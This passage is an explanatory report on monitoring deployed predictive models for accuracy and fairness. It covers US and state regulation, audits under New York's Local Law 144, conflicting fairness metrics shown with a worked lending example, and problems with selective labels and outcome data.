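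What counts as a violation of civil rights law has become less certain. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a rule or system that is neutral on its face can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. For example, a lender's model that doesn't use race as an input might still flag creditworthy applicants in one racial group as risky far more often than those in others, because it penalises short credit histories. A fairness gap like this is often the first evidence in a disparate impact case.

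In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, arguing that the doctrine pushes employers and others to take race into account. That July, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact in lending. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule stating that the main federal law on credit discrimination does not cover disparate impact.

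An executive order cannot repeal a statute, however. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it also applies to housing, which matters for mortgages. States also have their own laws. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, including that it had failed to test its AI underwriting model for disparate impact. A lender that stopped measuring fairness because federal examiners had lost interest would be taking a considerable risk in states like Massachusetts.

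### Hiring audits in New York and a delayed law in Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144 is unusual because it requires private companies to measure group differences and publish the results. Employers may use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the audit online and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use can count as a separate violation.

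The auditor compares how often the tool selects people, or gives them an above-median score, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not set a result that the tool has to achieve, and it does not require anybody to check whether the tool is right. That second omission matters more than it may seem. Take the employer's screening tool after its update, when it was correct for 85% of men and 60% of women, and suppose that half of the applicants in each group are qualified:

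| | Men (800) | Women (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 340 | 60 |
| Qualified and rejected | 60 | 40 |
| Unqualified and selected | 60 | 40 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 340 | 60 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 60% |

The tool selects half of the men and half of the women, so the audit would find no difference between them. Yet it rejects 40% of the qualified women and only 15% of the qualified men. An employer could publish a perfect result every year without discovering this problem.

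Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that required deployers of high-risk AI in areas such as lending, employment and health care to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. They would have had to run a risk management programme, carry out impact assessments and review each system at least once a year. In August 2025, before these duties took effect, the legislature delayed their start from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time to revise the law. In December 2025, President Trump criticised the law by name in an executive order directed against state AI laws. Given the planned revision, a deployer would need to check what the state has since changed before basing a monitoring plan on the original text.

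### Medical devices and the management standard

Under federal law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical AI as a device. Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and manufacturers must also report certain malfunctions. These rules work better for a broken pump than for a model that gradually becomes less accurate. If a sepsis alert never comes and the patient dies, the staff may blame the infection and have no reason to suspect the software.

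The FDA can ask for more in individual cases. A manufacturer can update its model without a new application each time if the agency has approved a plan for the changes in advance, including how the manufacturer will test them. In September 2025, the agency asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, which suggests it had not yet settled on a general method.

Organisations that want outside recognition can adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. Unlike the NIST framework, it allows an independent body to certify that an organisation complies. The organisation has to decide what to monitor, how and when, keep records of the results, and carry out internal audits and management reviews. Certification covers a company's system for managing its AI rather than the accuracy of any particular model, so a lender could in principle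 be certified while its loan-default model had a precision of 35%, provided it had followed its own procedures.

### How many organisations comply

The best evidence on a mandatory rule comes from New York City's Local Law 144. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

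The share of employers that broke the law may be lower than 95%. Some probably used no automated hiring tool, and others could argue that theirs did not "substantially assist" a decision, because a recruiter always had the final say. Employers make that judgement themselves and don't have to publish it. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law, which is what the paper's title means.

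The New York State Comptroller audited the city department that enforces the law. The audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the department had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Low numbers are to be expected, because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, let alone how it treated other people. When the auditors called the city's information line about hiring tools, 75% of their test calls did not reach the right department.

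The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They could not confirm these as violations because, like the students, they had difficulty establishing which tools the law covered. Even so, the difference suggests that the department's reviews were not thorough enough to catch companies that ignored the law.

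Hospitals are under much less compulsion. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed responses from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 survey. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% said they had tested models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% said they had tested them for bias. Federal figures for 2024 were higher, with roughly four in five hospitals that used such models reporting some evaluation for accuracy and three in four for bias.

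Both surveys relied on hospitals' own reports, and a hospital that had once tested one model on a few hundred patients could give the same answer as one that tested all its models every month. The figures are therefore probably an upper limit on serious monitoring. The lower figures for bias are still informative, because a hospital that has local data on accuracy has already done much of the work needed to check for bias. It often lacks reliable information about which groups patients belong to, or enough patients in each group.

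The 61% figure for hospitals and the 5% figure for employers were measured too differently to show that voluntary monitoring works better. The hospital figure covers only organisations that use models, and relies on what they reported. The employer figure includes companies that may have no tool, and counts only documents that a student could find. If New York's employers had answered a survey, many more would presumably have said that they test their hiring tools.

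### Whether to make monitoring compulsory

Critics argue that mandates produce paperwork, and Local Law 144 supports this view to some extent. An employer can comply by producing an annual document about selection rates, without acting on a bad result. An employer that publishes an unfavourable audit also gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, while one that publishes nothing risks a small fine from a department that found one violation among 32 companies, so a careful lawyer might well advise against publishing. Detailed rules can also lead companies to measure only what the law lists, as with the screening tool that selected men and women equally often.

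Hospital surveys show how much monitoring organisations skip when it is voluntary. In 2023, about four in ten hospitals that used predictive models had not reported checking their accuracy on local patients, although mistakes can be fatal and the first version of Epic's sepsis model had already received a lot of bad publicity. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to carry out local tests. Patients at poorer hospitals are thus less likely to benefit from monitoring, and those hospitals need money as well as goodwill to hire the analysts they lack.

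This last finding also complicates the case for a mandate. A poorly funded hospital that had to monitor every model might buy the cheapest report, or stop using a model that was helping its patients. Requiring developers to do part of the work, as Article 72 of the AI Act does, is more promising, because one company can analyse data from hundreds of hospitals for much less than they would spend doing it separately. The hospitals would still have to supply data on outcomes, and someone independent would have to check the developer's figures.

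The paperwork objection is strongest against rules like New York's, which require a document but let employers decide whether they are covered. The city could partly fix this by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses an automated hiring tool and to explain any exemption it claims. Inspectors could then sample from these declarations instead of waiting for complaints. They would also need the skill to recognise a violation, and the comptroller's re-examination of the 32 companies suggests that this skill was scarce.

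## Choosing measures of accuracy and fairness

Laws and frameworks mostly let deployers choose what to measure, and that choice can determine the result. On the same data, the lender's model is fair by some common measures and unfair by others. Several of these measures conflict mathematically whenever two groups have different base rates, with a few narrow exceptions, so more data will not resolve the disagreement.

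### Accuracy and the cut-off

In group A, the lender's model and a model that flags nobody are both right about 80% of applicants, but they would earn the lender very different amounts. Suppose the lender earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $4,000 on one that defaults. If it lends to everybody in group A, it breaks even, because it earns $800,000 from the 800 who repay and loses $800,000 on the 200 who default. If it uses its model, it lends to 680 who repay and 80 who default, for a net gain of $360,000. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it weights both kinds of error equally.

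The same sums determine the cut-off, the predicted risk at which the lender starts refusing loans. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive a general formula from the value of each correct decision and the cost of each wrong one:

cut-off = (value of a correct approval + cost of a wrong refusal) ÷ (sum of the values of both correct decisions and the costs of both wrong ones)

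The lender gains $1,000 from a correct approval and loses $4,000 on a wrong one. If refusals earn and cost it nothing, the cut-off is a 20% risk that the approval is wrong (1,000 ÷ 5,000), because the expected gain equals the expected loss at that risk.

A creditworthy applicant is also harmed when the lender refuses a loan. If the lender counts that harm as another $1,000, the cut-off rises to 2,000 ÷ 6,000, or 33%, and more people get loans. Default also harms borrowers, through fees and damaged credit, and counting that harm lowers the cut-off. The cut-off therefore depends on whose losses the lender includes, which is not a statistical question.

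Many teams track the area under the ROC curve. For a lending model, this is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. It doesn't depend on a cut-off, so it is useful for comparing models but can't be used to detect a poor choice of cut-off by the lender.

### Six definitions of fairness

The lender also has 1,000 applicants from group B, whose base rate is 10%, half that of group A. The model flags 120 of them, 60 correctly.

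| Group B | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 840 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The table below lists the usual definitions. P stands for probability, so P(flag given repay) is, among people who would repay, the share the model flags. Each group definition requires the quantity in the third column to be the same in both groups.

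| Definition | Question | Quantity | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates (demographic parity) | Does the model flag both groups equally often? | P(flag) | 24% | 12% |
| Equal true positive rates | Does it catch the same share of defaulters? | P(flag given default) | 60% | 60% |
| Equalised odds | Are both error rates the same? | P(flag given default) and P(flag given repay) | 60% and 15% | 60% and 6.7% |
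| Equal precision (predictive parity) | Does a flag mean the same risk? | P(default given flag) | 50% | 50% |
| Calibration within groups | Does a predicted risk of 20% mean 20% in each group? | P(default given score s), which must equal s | Depends on the scores | Depends on the scores |
| Individual fairness | Do similar applicants get similar results? | A limit on the difference between any two people | No group figure | No group figure |

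**Demographic parity** is the easiest measure to check because it needs no ground truth, but it is a poor guide to how well a system treats people. The employer's screening tool satisfied it by selecting half of the men and half of the women, yet the tool rejected far more of the qualified women than of the qualified men. A perfect model would fail demographic parity because it would flag 20% of group A and 10% of group B.

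Equal true positive rates are often called **equal opportunity**, a name that can mislead a lender. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines the term for the favourable outcome, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. The paper's positive case is somebody who repays, but the lender's model treats a defaulter as the positive case, so for the lender equal opportunity means equal *false* positive rates. The model approves 85% of the creditworthy applicants in group A and 93.3% of those in group B, so it does not provide equal opportunity. An analyst who copied the formula without checking which outcome counted as positive would compare the model's true positive rates, which are 60% in both groups, and wrongly report a pass.

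Two groups can have equal precision but different default rates among unflagged applicants. Here, 50% of the flagged applicants in each group would default, but 10.5% of the unflagged applicants in group A would default, compared with 4.5% in group B.

**Calibration within groups** is checked at every score, and it can reveal errors that an overall check would miss. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example from Broward County, Florida, where the COMPAS tool scored criminal defendants from one to ten for their risk of reoffending. Fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. A judge who treated all defendants with that score alike would have been harsher on women than their risk justified.

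Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed **individual fairness**. For any two people x and y, they require

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where d is how different the two people are for the purpose of the task, M(x) is the set of probabilities of each outcome for x, and D is the difference between the two sets. If two loan applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of a refusal may differ by at most five percentage points. A strict cut-off breaks this rule, because two nearly identical applicants on either side of it have a 0% and a 100% chance of refusal. The lender would have to make some decisions at random or apply the test to predicted risks instead.

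The main difficulty is choosing d, the measure of how similar two people are. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) points out that somebody has to define this similarity, and that the test is of little use for comparing people who are not similar. Still, the test is practical for monitoring. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) measures how sharply predicted premiums change between similar customers and summarizes the results by their 95th percentile. A lender could calculate the same measure for its own predictions every week without knowing who defaulted or which group anybody belongs to.

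### Why the measures conflict

The lender's model has the same precision and true positive rate for both groups, yet it wrongly flags creditworthy applicants in group A more than twice as often as those in group B. This happens because a larger share of applicants in group A are not creditworthy.

Take N applicants with a base rate of p. There are p × N real cases, and the model catches a share of them equal to the true positive rate (TPR). For each correct flag, there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrong ones, which at a precision of 50% means one wrong flag for each correct one. Multiplying these together gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing by the number of non-cases, (1 − p) × N, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

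FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × TPR

For group A, this is 0.25 × 1 × 0.6, or 15%, and for group B it is 0.111 × 1 × 0.6, or 6.7%. Only the first term differs, and it depends solely on the base rate.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this equation to prove that if two groups have different base rates, a model with equal precision for both groups at a given cut-off cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates at that cut-off. The result does not apply to two unusual kinds of model. If a model's flags are always right, its false positive rate is zero in both groups, even if it misses some cases. If its flags are always wrong, it misses every case, so its false negative rate is 100% in both groups.

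The proof helped to explain a public dispute about COMPAS. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that the label was equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 of the defendants and found that 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended on record, so both claims could be true. Criminal history explained only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

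A deployer has to give up at least one kind of equality. If the lender kept precision at 50% and lowered group A's false positive rate to 6.7% to match group B's, it could catch only 27% of the defaulters in group A instead of 60%. Raising group B's rate to 15% at the same precision would require the lender to catch 135% of the defaulters in group B, which is impossible. If it gave up equal precision and let group B's false positive rate rise to 15%, it would refuse another 75 creditworthy people in group B without helping anybody in group A.

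Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for models that output probabilities. They set three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who turn out to be real cases have the same average score in both groups.
- People who turn out to be non-cases have the same average score in both groups.

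All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or if the information available allows perfect prediction. The reason takes a few lines. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate p. If real cases have an average score of m₁ and non-cases an average of m₀, then p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀, which rearranges to

m₀ = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − m₁)

If m₁ and m₀ are the same in both groups, p must also be the same, unless prediction is perfect (m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0).

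Suppose the lender assigns a predicted risk of 50% to every flagged applicant, 10.5% to unflagged applicants in group A, and 4.5% to unflagged applicants in group B. These scores are calibrated, but creditworthy applicants have an average predicted risk of 16% in group A and 8% in group B.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a system nearly satisfies all three conditions, the base rates must be nearly equal or prediction nearly perfect. Their results apply to any method of assigning scores, including human judgement, so the lender would face the same limits if it went back to loan officers.

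The conflict affects monitoring even if the model doesn't change. In the improved economy described earlier, group A's base rate fell from 20% to 12% while the model's true and false positive rates stayed the same. If nothing changed in group B, the gap in precision would grow from zero to 15 percentage points, the gap in flag rates would narrow from 12 points to about eight, and the gap in false positive rates would stay at about eight. Managers would conclude that fairness had worsened, improved or stayed the same, depending on which gap they tracked.

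### The four-fifths rule and other triggers

In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If a group's selection rate was less than four fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally treated this as evidence of adverse impact. Lenders can use the same calculation, but the result depends on which decision they count.

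Assume again that every applicant without a flag gets a loan. The lender approves 76% of group A and 88% of group B, a ratio of 0.86, so it passes. It refuses 24% of group A and 12% of group B. If it divides the lower refusal rate by the higher one, the same decisions give a ratio of 0.5, and it fails badly. The difference is 12 percentage points either way, which is one advantage of subtracting instead of dividing.

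A third option is a significance test, which estimates how easily chance alone could have produced the gap. The examples below show how the three options can lead to different conclusions. The last column uses the common 5% significance level.

| Applicants per group | Approval rates | Difference | Ratio of approvals | Ratio of refusals | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 76% and 88% | 12 points | 0.86 | 0.50 | Yes |
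| 50 | 76% and 88% | 12 points | 0.86 | 0.50 | No |
| 100,000 | 98% and 99% | 1 point | 0.99 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 6% and 10% | 4 points | 0.60 | 0.96 | Yes |

Differences are the easiest to convert into numbers of people. A gap of 12 percentage points means 120 more refusals per 1,000 applicants. But differences can make a gap look small when the outcome is rare. In the last row, a four-point difference means that one group is only 60% as likely as the other to get a loan. Ratios show this, but they can also exaggerate trivial gaps, as in the third row. A significance test measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the gap, so a large lender will find almost every gap significant and a small one may never find any that are.

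An alarm should depend on both the size of a problem and the strength of the evidence for it. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, built monitors that process a stream of decisions, such as a bank's loan decisions, and update an estimate of the chosen measure and its margin of error after each one. The lender could sound an alarm only when the whole range of plausible values lies beyond its limit. It should also decide in advance whether to count approvals or refusals. Refusals are the better choice for this lender because they are the harm it wants to track.

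The four-fifths rule, part of the Uniform Guidelines, has lost much of its official standing. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on legal questions, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. On 8 December, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 to rescind them, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*.

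Employers still have reasons to do the calculation. Disparate impact remains part of the statute, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) explains, so an employer can still face a claim. The National Law Review adds that comparing outcomes between groups is a statistical method, not a legal theory, and that data can serve as evidence of intentional discrimination. The change matters more for how an employer responds to the result, because adjusting a tool by race to reach a ratio of 0.8 now carries a greater legal risk than measuring the ratio and looking for the cause.

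### When groups differ in real risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that unequal error rates often aren't evidence of unfairness. Suppose the lender knew every applicant's true risk and applied the same 20% cut-off to everyone. The applicants it flags each have a risk of 50%, and the others have a risk of 10.5% in group A or 4.5% in group B. The expected results match the lender's tables, with false positive rates of 15% in group A and 6.7% in group B. The rates differ because group A contains more high-risk applicants, even though the lender judged every applicant's risk correctly and held everyone to the same standard.

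This problem is called infra-marginality. An error rate averages over everyone on one side of the cut-off, so it depends on how risk is spread within a group as well as on where the lender sets the cut-off. To equalise the false positive rates, the lender could approve 133 of the 240 flagged applicants in group A, half of whom would default, or refuse about 79 low-risk applicants in group B, of whom 75 would have repaid.

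Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to estimate what different rules would cost a hypothetical lender. They compared each rule with setting the most profitable cut-off for each racial group.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalised odds is costly for the lender because it has to be as inaccurate with every group as with the group whose scores are least informative. The exact percentages are only rough, since the study counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than a default on a particular new loan. The last three rules would also normally need different cut-offs for different races, which US credit law would almost certainly forbid.

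The objection is a good reason not to equalise error rates automatically, but a weaker reason not to measure them, because it assumes the lender's risk estimates are good. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves describe how a bank could discriminate with calibrated scores by basing its estimates only on neighbourhood and ignoring income and credit history. If majority and minority applicants in each neighbourhood defaulted at the same rate, the scores would be calibrated, but the bank would still turn away creditworthy minority applicants who lived in high-risk areas. A high false positive rate for minority applicants would be a useful clue that this was happening.

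Accuracy on average also doesn't help the people the model misjudges. A creditworthy applicant in group A is more than twice as likely to be turned down as one in group B, because the model cannot tell creditworthy applicants from people who would default. Hardt and colleagues argue that the decision-maker should bear the burden of this uncertainty, since it can invest in better data and the applicant cannot. Better prediction shrinks the gap. If precision rose to 80% in both groups with the same true positive rate, the false positive rates would drop to 3.8% in group A and 1.7% in group B.

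*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) instead proposes measuring how far a model's decisions depart from those made by applying a single cut-off to everyone's true risk. This measure fits the objection well, but a deployer never observes anyone's true risk, only whether the person defaulted.

Statistics alone cannot establish whether a system is fair. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases with identical data on groups, scores and outcomes. In one, the best score uses something like the language people speak at home, which is only a proxy for their group. In the other, it uses something like income, which directly affects whether they repay a loan. Many people would call the first case unfair and the second fair, but no measure calculated from those data can distinguish them. Someone who understands the inputs has to examine them. Hardt and colleagues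 therefore describe their method as "measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness", and a monitoring team would do well to treat a fairness gap as a reason to investigate.

### When the recorded outcomes are biased

Both sides of that argument rely on records of what happened, and those records may be unfair. COMPAS is supposed to predict reoffending, but the data include only offences that came to official attention. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people counted as non-reoffenders may therefore have committed another crime. If police catch offenders in one group more often, that group's recorded base rate will be too high, and comparisons of error rates will be misleading.

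Defaults are easier to record, but lenders influence them. Suppose staff offer payment plans more readily to borrowers in group B who fall behind. Of the 120 flagged applicants in group A who defaulted, perhaps 30 would have repaid with the same help. The model's precision for group A would then be 90 out of 240, or 37.5%, and would no longer equal its precision for group B.

Better modelling does not solve this, because a model that predicted the biased records perfectly would satisfy equalised odds, equal precision and calibration while still reproducing the bias.

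One remedy is to choose an outcome that leaves less room for discretion. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crimes instead of minor offences, because researchers believe these arrests are less biased. The lender could likewise count payments that are 90 days late instead of waiting for its staff to declare a default, although payment plans would affect that figure too. It could also monitor selection rates, which do not depend on recorded outcomes. The best argument for using demographic parity as a monitoring measure, despite its faults, is that it shows a large gap in refusals even if the records make the gap look justified.

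### Choosing for a particular system

The choice of measure should start with who is harmed by each error. With sepsis alerts, missing a case is the worse error, so a hospital should watch for gaps in the true positive rate between groups. The lender's wrong flags harm creditworthy applicants, so its main fairness measure should be the false positive rate. Chouldechova shows that when a high-risk label brings a fixed penalty, a gap in false positive rates leads directly to unequal harm. If a wrong refusal costs an applicant $1,000, the average loss among creditworthy people is $150 in group A and $67 in group B.

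The right measures for a score depend on how people use it. Some risk scores for offenders determine who gets help, and the people who lose out are those the tool fails to flag. If the lender used predicted risks to set interest rates instead of to refuse loans, calibration would matter most. A model that treats groups equally at one cut-off can easily stop doing so at another (*Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification*, 2020), so a lender that moves its cut-off from 20% to 33% needs to recalculate its fairness gaps.

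The best measure may be impossible to observe. The lender's true and false positive rates, like precision, depend on what refused applicants would have done, so the lender can observe only refusals and defaults among the people it approved. Approved borrowers default at a rate of 10.5% in group A and 4.5% in group B. A single cut-off can produce that gap when the groups differ in risk, so the gap does not by itself show that the lender is too lenient with group A. The lender should track both refusal and default rates as substitutes and periodically estimate the false positive rate by other means.

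Its monitoring plan has another gap, because the fairness triggers measure changes since launch. At launch, the model flagged 24% of group A and 12% of group B, and the alarm would not go off until that 12-point difference reached 17 points. This is suitable for detecting fairness drift, but it doesn't test whether the original difference is acceptable. Somebody has to decide that separately and write down why.

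That decision should not rest with the modelling team alone. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately do not recommend which kind of fairness to give up, and the choice cannot be derived mathematically. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose the definition of similarity, or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and that it should be public and open to revision. Few lenders have a regulator willing to do this. Senior managers could reasonably decide instead, after hearing from lawyers, loan officers and people from the affected groups, and they should record the decision before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, the lender could truthfully report equal precision and equal true positive rates and leave out the false positive rates.

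## Finding out whether outputs were right

Calculating accuracy and most measures of fairness requires knowing which outputs were correct. Once a system is in use, the correct answers come late, cost money to obtain, or never come.

### Late, costly and missing answers

A five-year loan can default in its fourth year. Of the 80 borrowers in group A who default without having been flagged, perhaps 20 do so within six months. A default rate calculated at that point would be 2.6% instead of 10.5%, and the newest loans would always look the safest. The lender's plan avoids this by comparing loans of the same age. Counting only finished loans would create another bias, because the only recent loans with a final result are those that ended early. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, limited their sample of loans to an earlier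 period for this reason. They note that, similarly, a bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer disputes the payment, and a subscription service learns that a customer has left only after a period of inactivity.

Other outputs can be checked only if someone pays for the work. For example, a clinician has to read the notes to find out whether a patient without a sepsis alert had sepsis. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such checks as manual and sporadic. It cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch.

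The lender's worst problem is the answers that never come, those for the applicants it refuses.

### How refusals distort the figures

Researchers use the term selective labels for outcomes that are visible only after certain decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have turned up in court.

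Suppose the lender refuses everyone its model flags and calculates its measures from approved applicants alone:

| Measure | True figure, A | True figure, B | Approved only, A | Approved only, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy looks better than it is in both groups, and the gap between them shrinks from ten percentage points to six. The false positive rate, which should be the lender's main fairness measure, becomes useless because no approved applicant has a flag, so the rate is zero for everybody. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove the general result that if a decision-maker looks only at people it accepted, the gap in equal opportunity is always zero, however unfair the decisions were.

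One lender has measured how much its refused applicants differed from those it accepted. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used data from Monedo, a company that made small loans and employed several of the researchers. Among 39,579 applicants accepted in the normal way, 39% were bad risks. Monedo had also approved 1,967 applicants at random, and 66% of those were bad. In a simulation with invented applicants, a test on accepted cases predicted that 1.4% of approved loans would go bad, when the true figure for new applicants was 21%.

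Without assumptions about the applicants it refused, the lender can calculate only upper and lower limits on the model's accuracy for each group. If all 240 refused applicants in group A would have defaulted, the model's accuracy for that group is 92%. If all of them would have repaid, it is 68%. The limits for group B are 96% and 84%. These ranges overlap, so the lender cannot tell from its records alone which group the model is more accurate for.

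Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) extend this reasoning in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. They show that an analyst can sometimes find another model that is more accurate for both groups, with no larger gap in selection rates, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. Getting exact figures instead of limits requires two assumptions. First, approval must depend only on recorded information, so that a refused applicant would have behaved like an approved one with the same record. Second, every kind of applicant must have some chance of approval. A strict cut-off breaks the second assumption because nobody above it gets a loan. Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy figures prepared for the EU AI Act could be wrong for this reason.

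### Ways to obtain the missing answers

Random review works well when a person can judge an output by looking at it, as with a chatbot's reply or a summary of medical notes. The sample has to be random because complaints and flagged cases are not typical, and reviewers should decide before they see the system's answer. Reviewing 400 cases at 15 minutes each takes 100 hours, and even 400 can be too few when errors are rare. In the two county emergency departments that used Epic's first sepsis model, 2.3% of visits without an alert involved sepsis, so a random sample of 400 of those visits would contain about nine missed cases. Review also exposes private records to more people, so a hospital should limit who does it. Review helps the lender less, because a loan officer who rereads a refused application can only give another opinion about whether the applicant would have repaid.

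The lender can find out whether flagged applicants would have repaid by approving some of them at random. Suppose it approves one in ten, which means 24 people in group A and 12 in group B. Each approved applicant represents ten flagged applicants, so if 12 of the 24 repay, the lender estimates that 120 flagged applicants in group A were creditworthy. That gives a false positive rate of 15%, the true figure. With only 24 loans, the estimate is rough, and anything from about 10% to 20% would be plausible. Ten times as many loans would narrow the range to about 13% to 17%.

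At the profits and losses assumed earlier, each of these loans loses $1,500 on average, so the 36 loans would cost $54,000, about 5% of the $1.04 million the lender earns from the 2,000 applicants. A cheaper version randomises only in a narrow band just above the cut-off. If applicants in the band have an average default risk of 25%, each loan loses only $250. But the lender then learns nothing about applicants its model scores as much riskier, some of whom may be creditworthy too.

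The ethical problem is that about half of the flagged applicants who get a loan will default, which can damage their credit for years. The other half get a loan that they deserved and would otherwise not have had. A lottery that gives people a chance is easier to defend than one that takes something away, so the lender should not refuse applicants below the cut-off at random. It should keep the trial loans small, exclude people who plainly cannot afford the repayments, and limit late fees. A hospital has less freedom to experiment in this way, because withholding sepsis alerts at random would show what the alerts achieve, but patients could die.

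Sometimes an organisation has already randomised without intending to. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) uses the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City. Lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, but lenient judges release some whom strict judges would have detained, and the behaviour of those defendants can then be observed. An earlier paper on bail, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020), estimated that an algorithm would recommend releasing white defendants at a rate eight percentage points higher than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A lender could do something similar if it assigned applications at random to loan officers who differed in how often they overruled the model.

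Proxies for the final outcome are cheaper and faster to collect. A lender might count a missed payment in the first three months as an early sign of default. But seasonal workers may miss early payments and still repay in full, so the lender should check the proxy against final outcomes, separately for each group. For refused applicants, it could buy credit bureau data on how they handled loans from other companies. That data leaves out anyone the other companies also refused, and the lender would be buying information about people who are not its customers.

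### Filling in outcomes with predictions

Lenders can also use a model to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues tested a method for evaluating credit models that treats each refused applicant's score as a probability of default. The method repeatedly draws outcomes at random from those probabilities, calculates performance measures across accepted and refused applicants each time, and averages the results. They checked the estimates against the randomly approved loans. The typical error in the area under the ROC curve was 0.011, compared with 0.123 when they ignored refused applicants. Giving more weight to accepted applicants who resembled the refused ones did not help; the error was 0.128.

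That is a large improvement, but it comes from one lender, and the lender has to keep data about people it turned away. The result also provides little evidence about fairness gaps. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the distortion in a group's measured accuracy depends on the group's refusal rate multiplied by the error in the lender's guesses about refused applicants. If the lender guesses that 60% of refused applicants in each group would default, when the truth is 50%, measured accuracy rises by 2.4 points for group A, which has a 24% refusal rate, and by 1.2 points for group B, which has a 12% refusal rate. If accuracy is really 10 points lower for group A, the measured gap is only 8.8 points, even though the guesses are equally wrong for both groups.

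### Tests for data drift

Some monitors don't need correct answers, and the simplest of these check for data drift. An analyst saves a reference batch of inputs from a period when the model worked well, then tests whether a recent batch could plausibly have come from the same population. For a single input such as income, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of applicants below each income level in the two batches and uses the largest difference. Dolin and colleagues list other tests that can compare many inputs at once.

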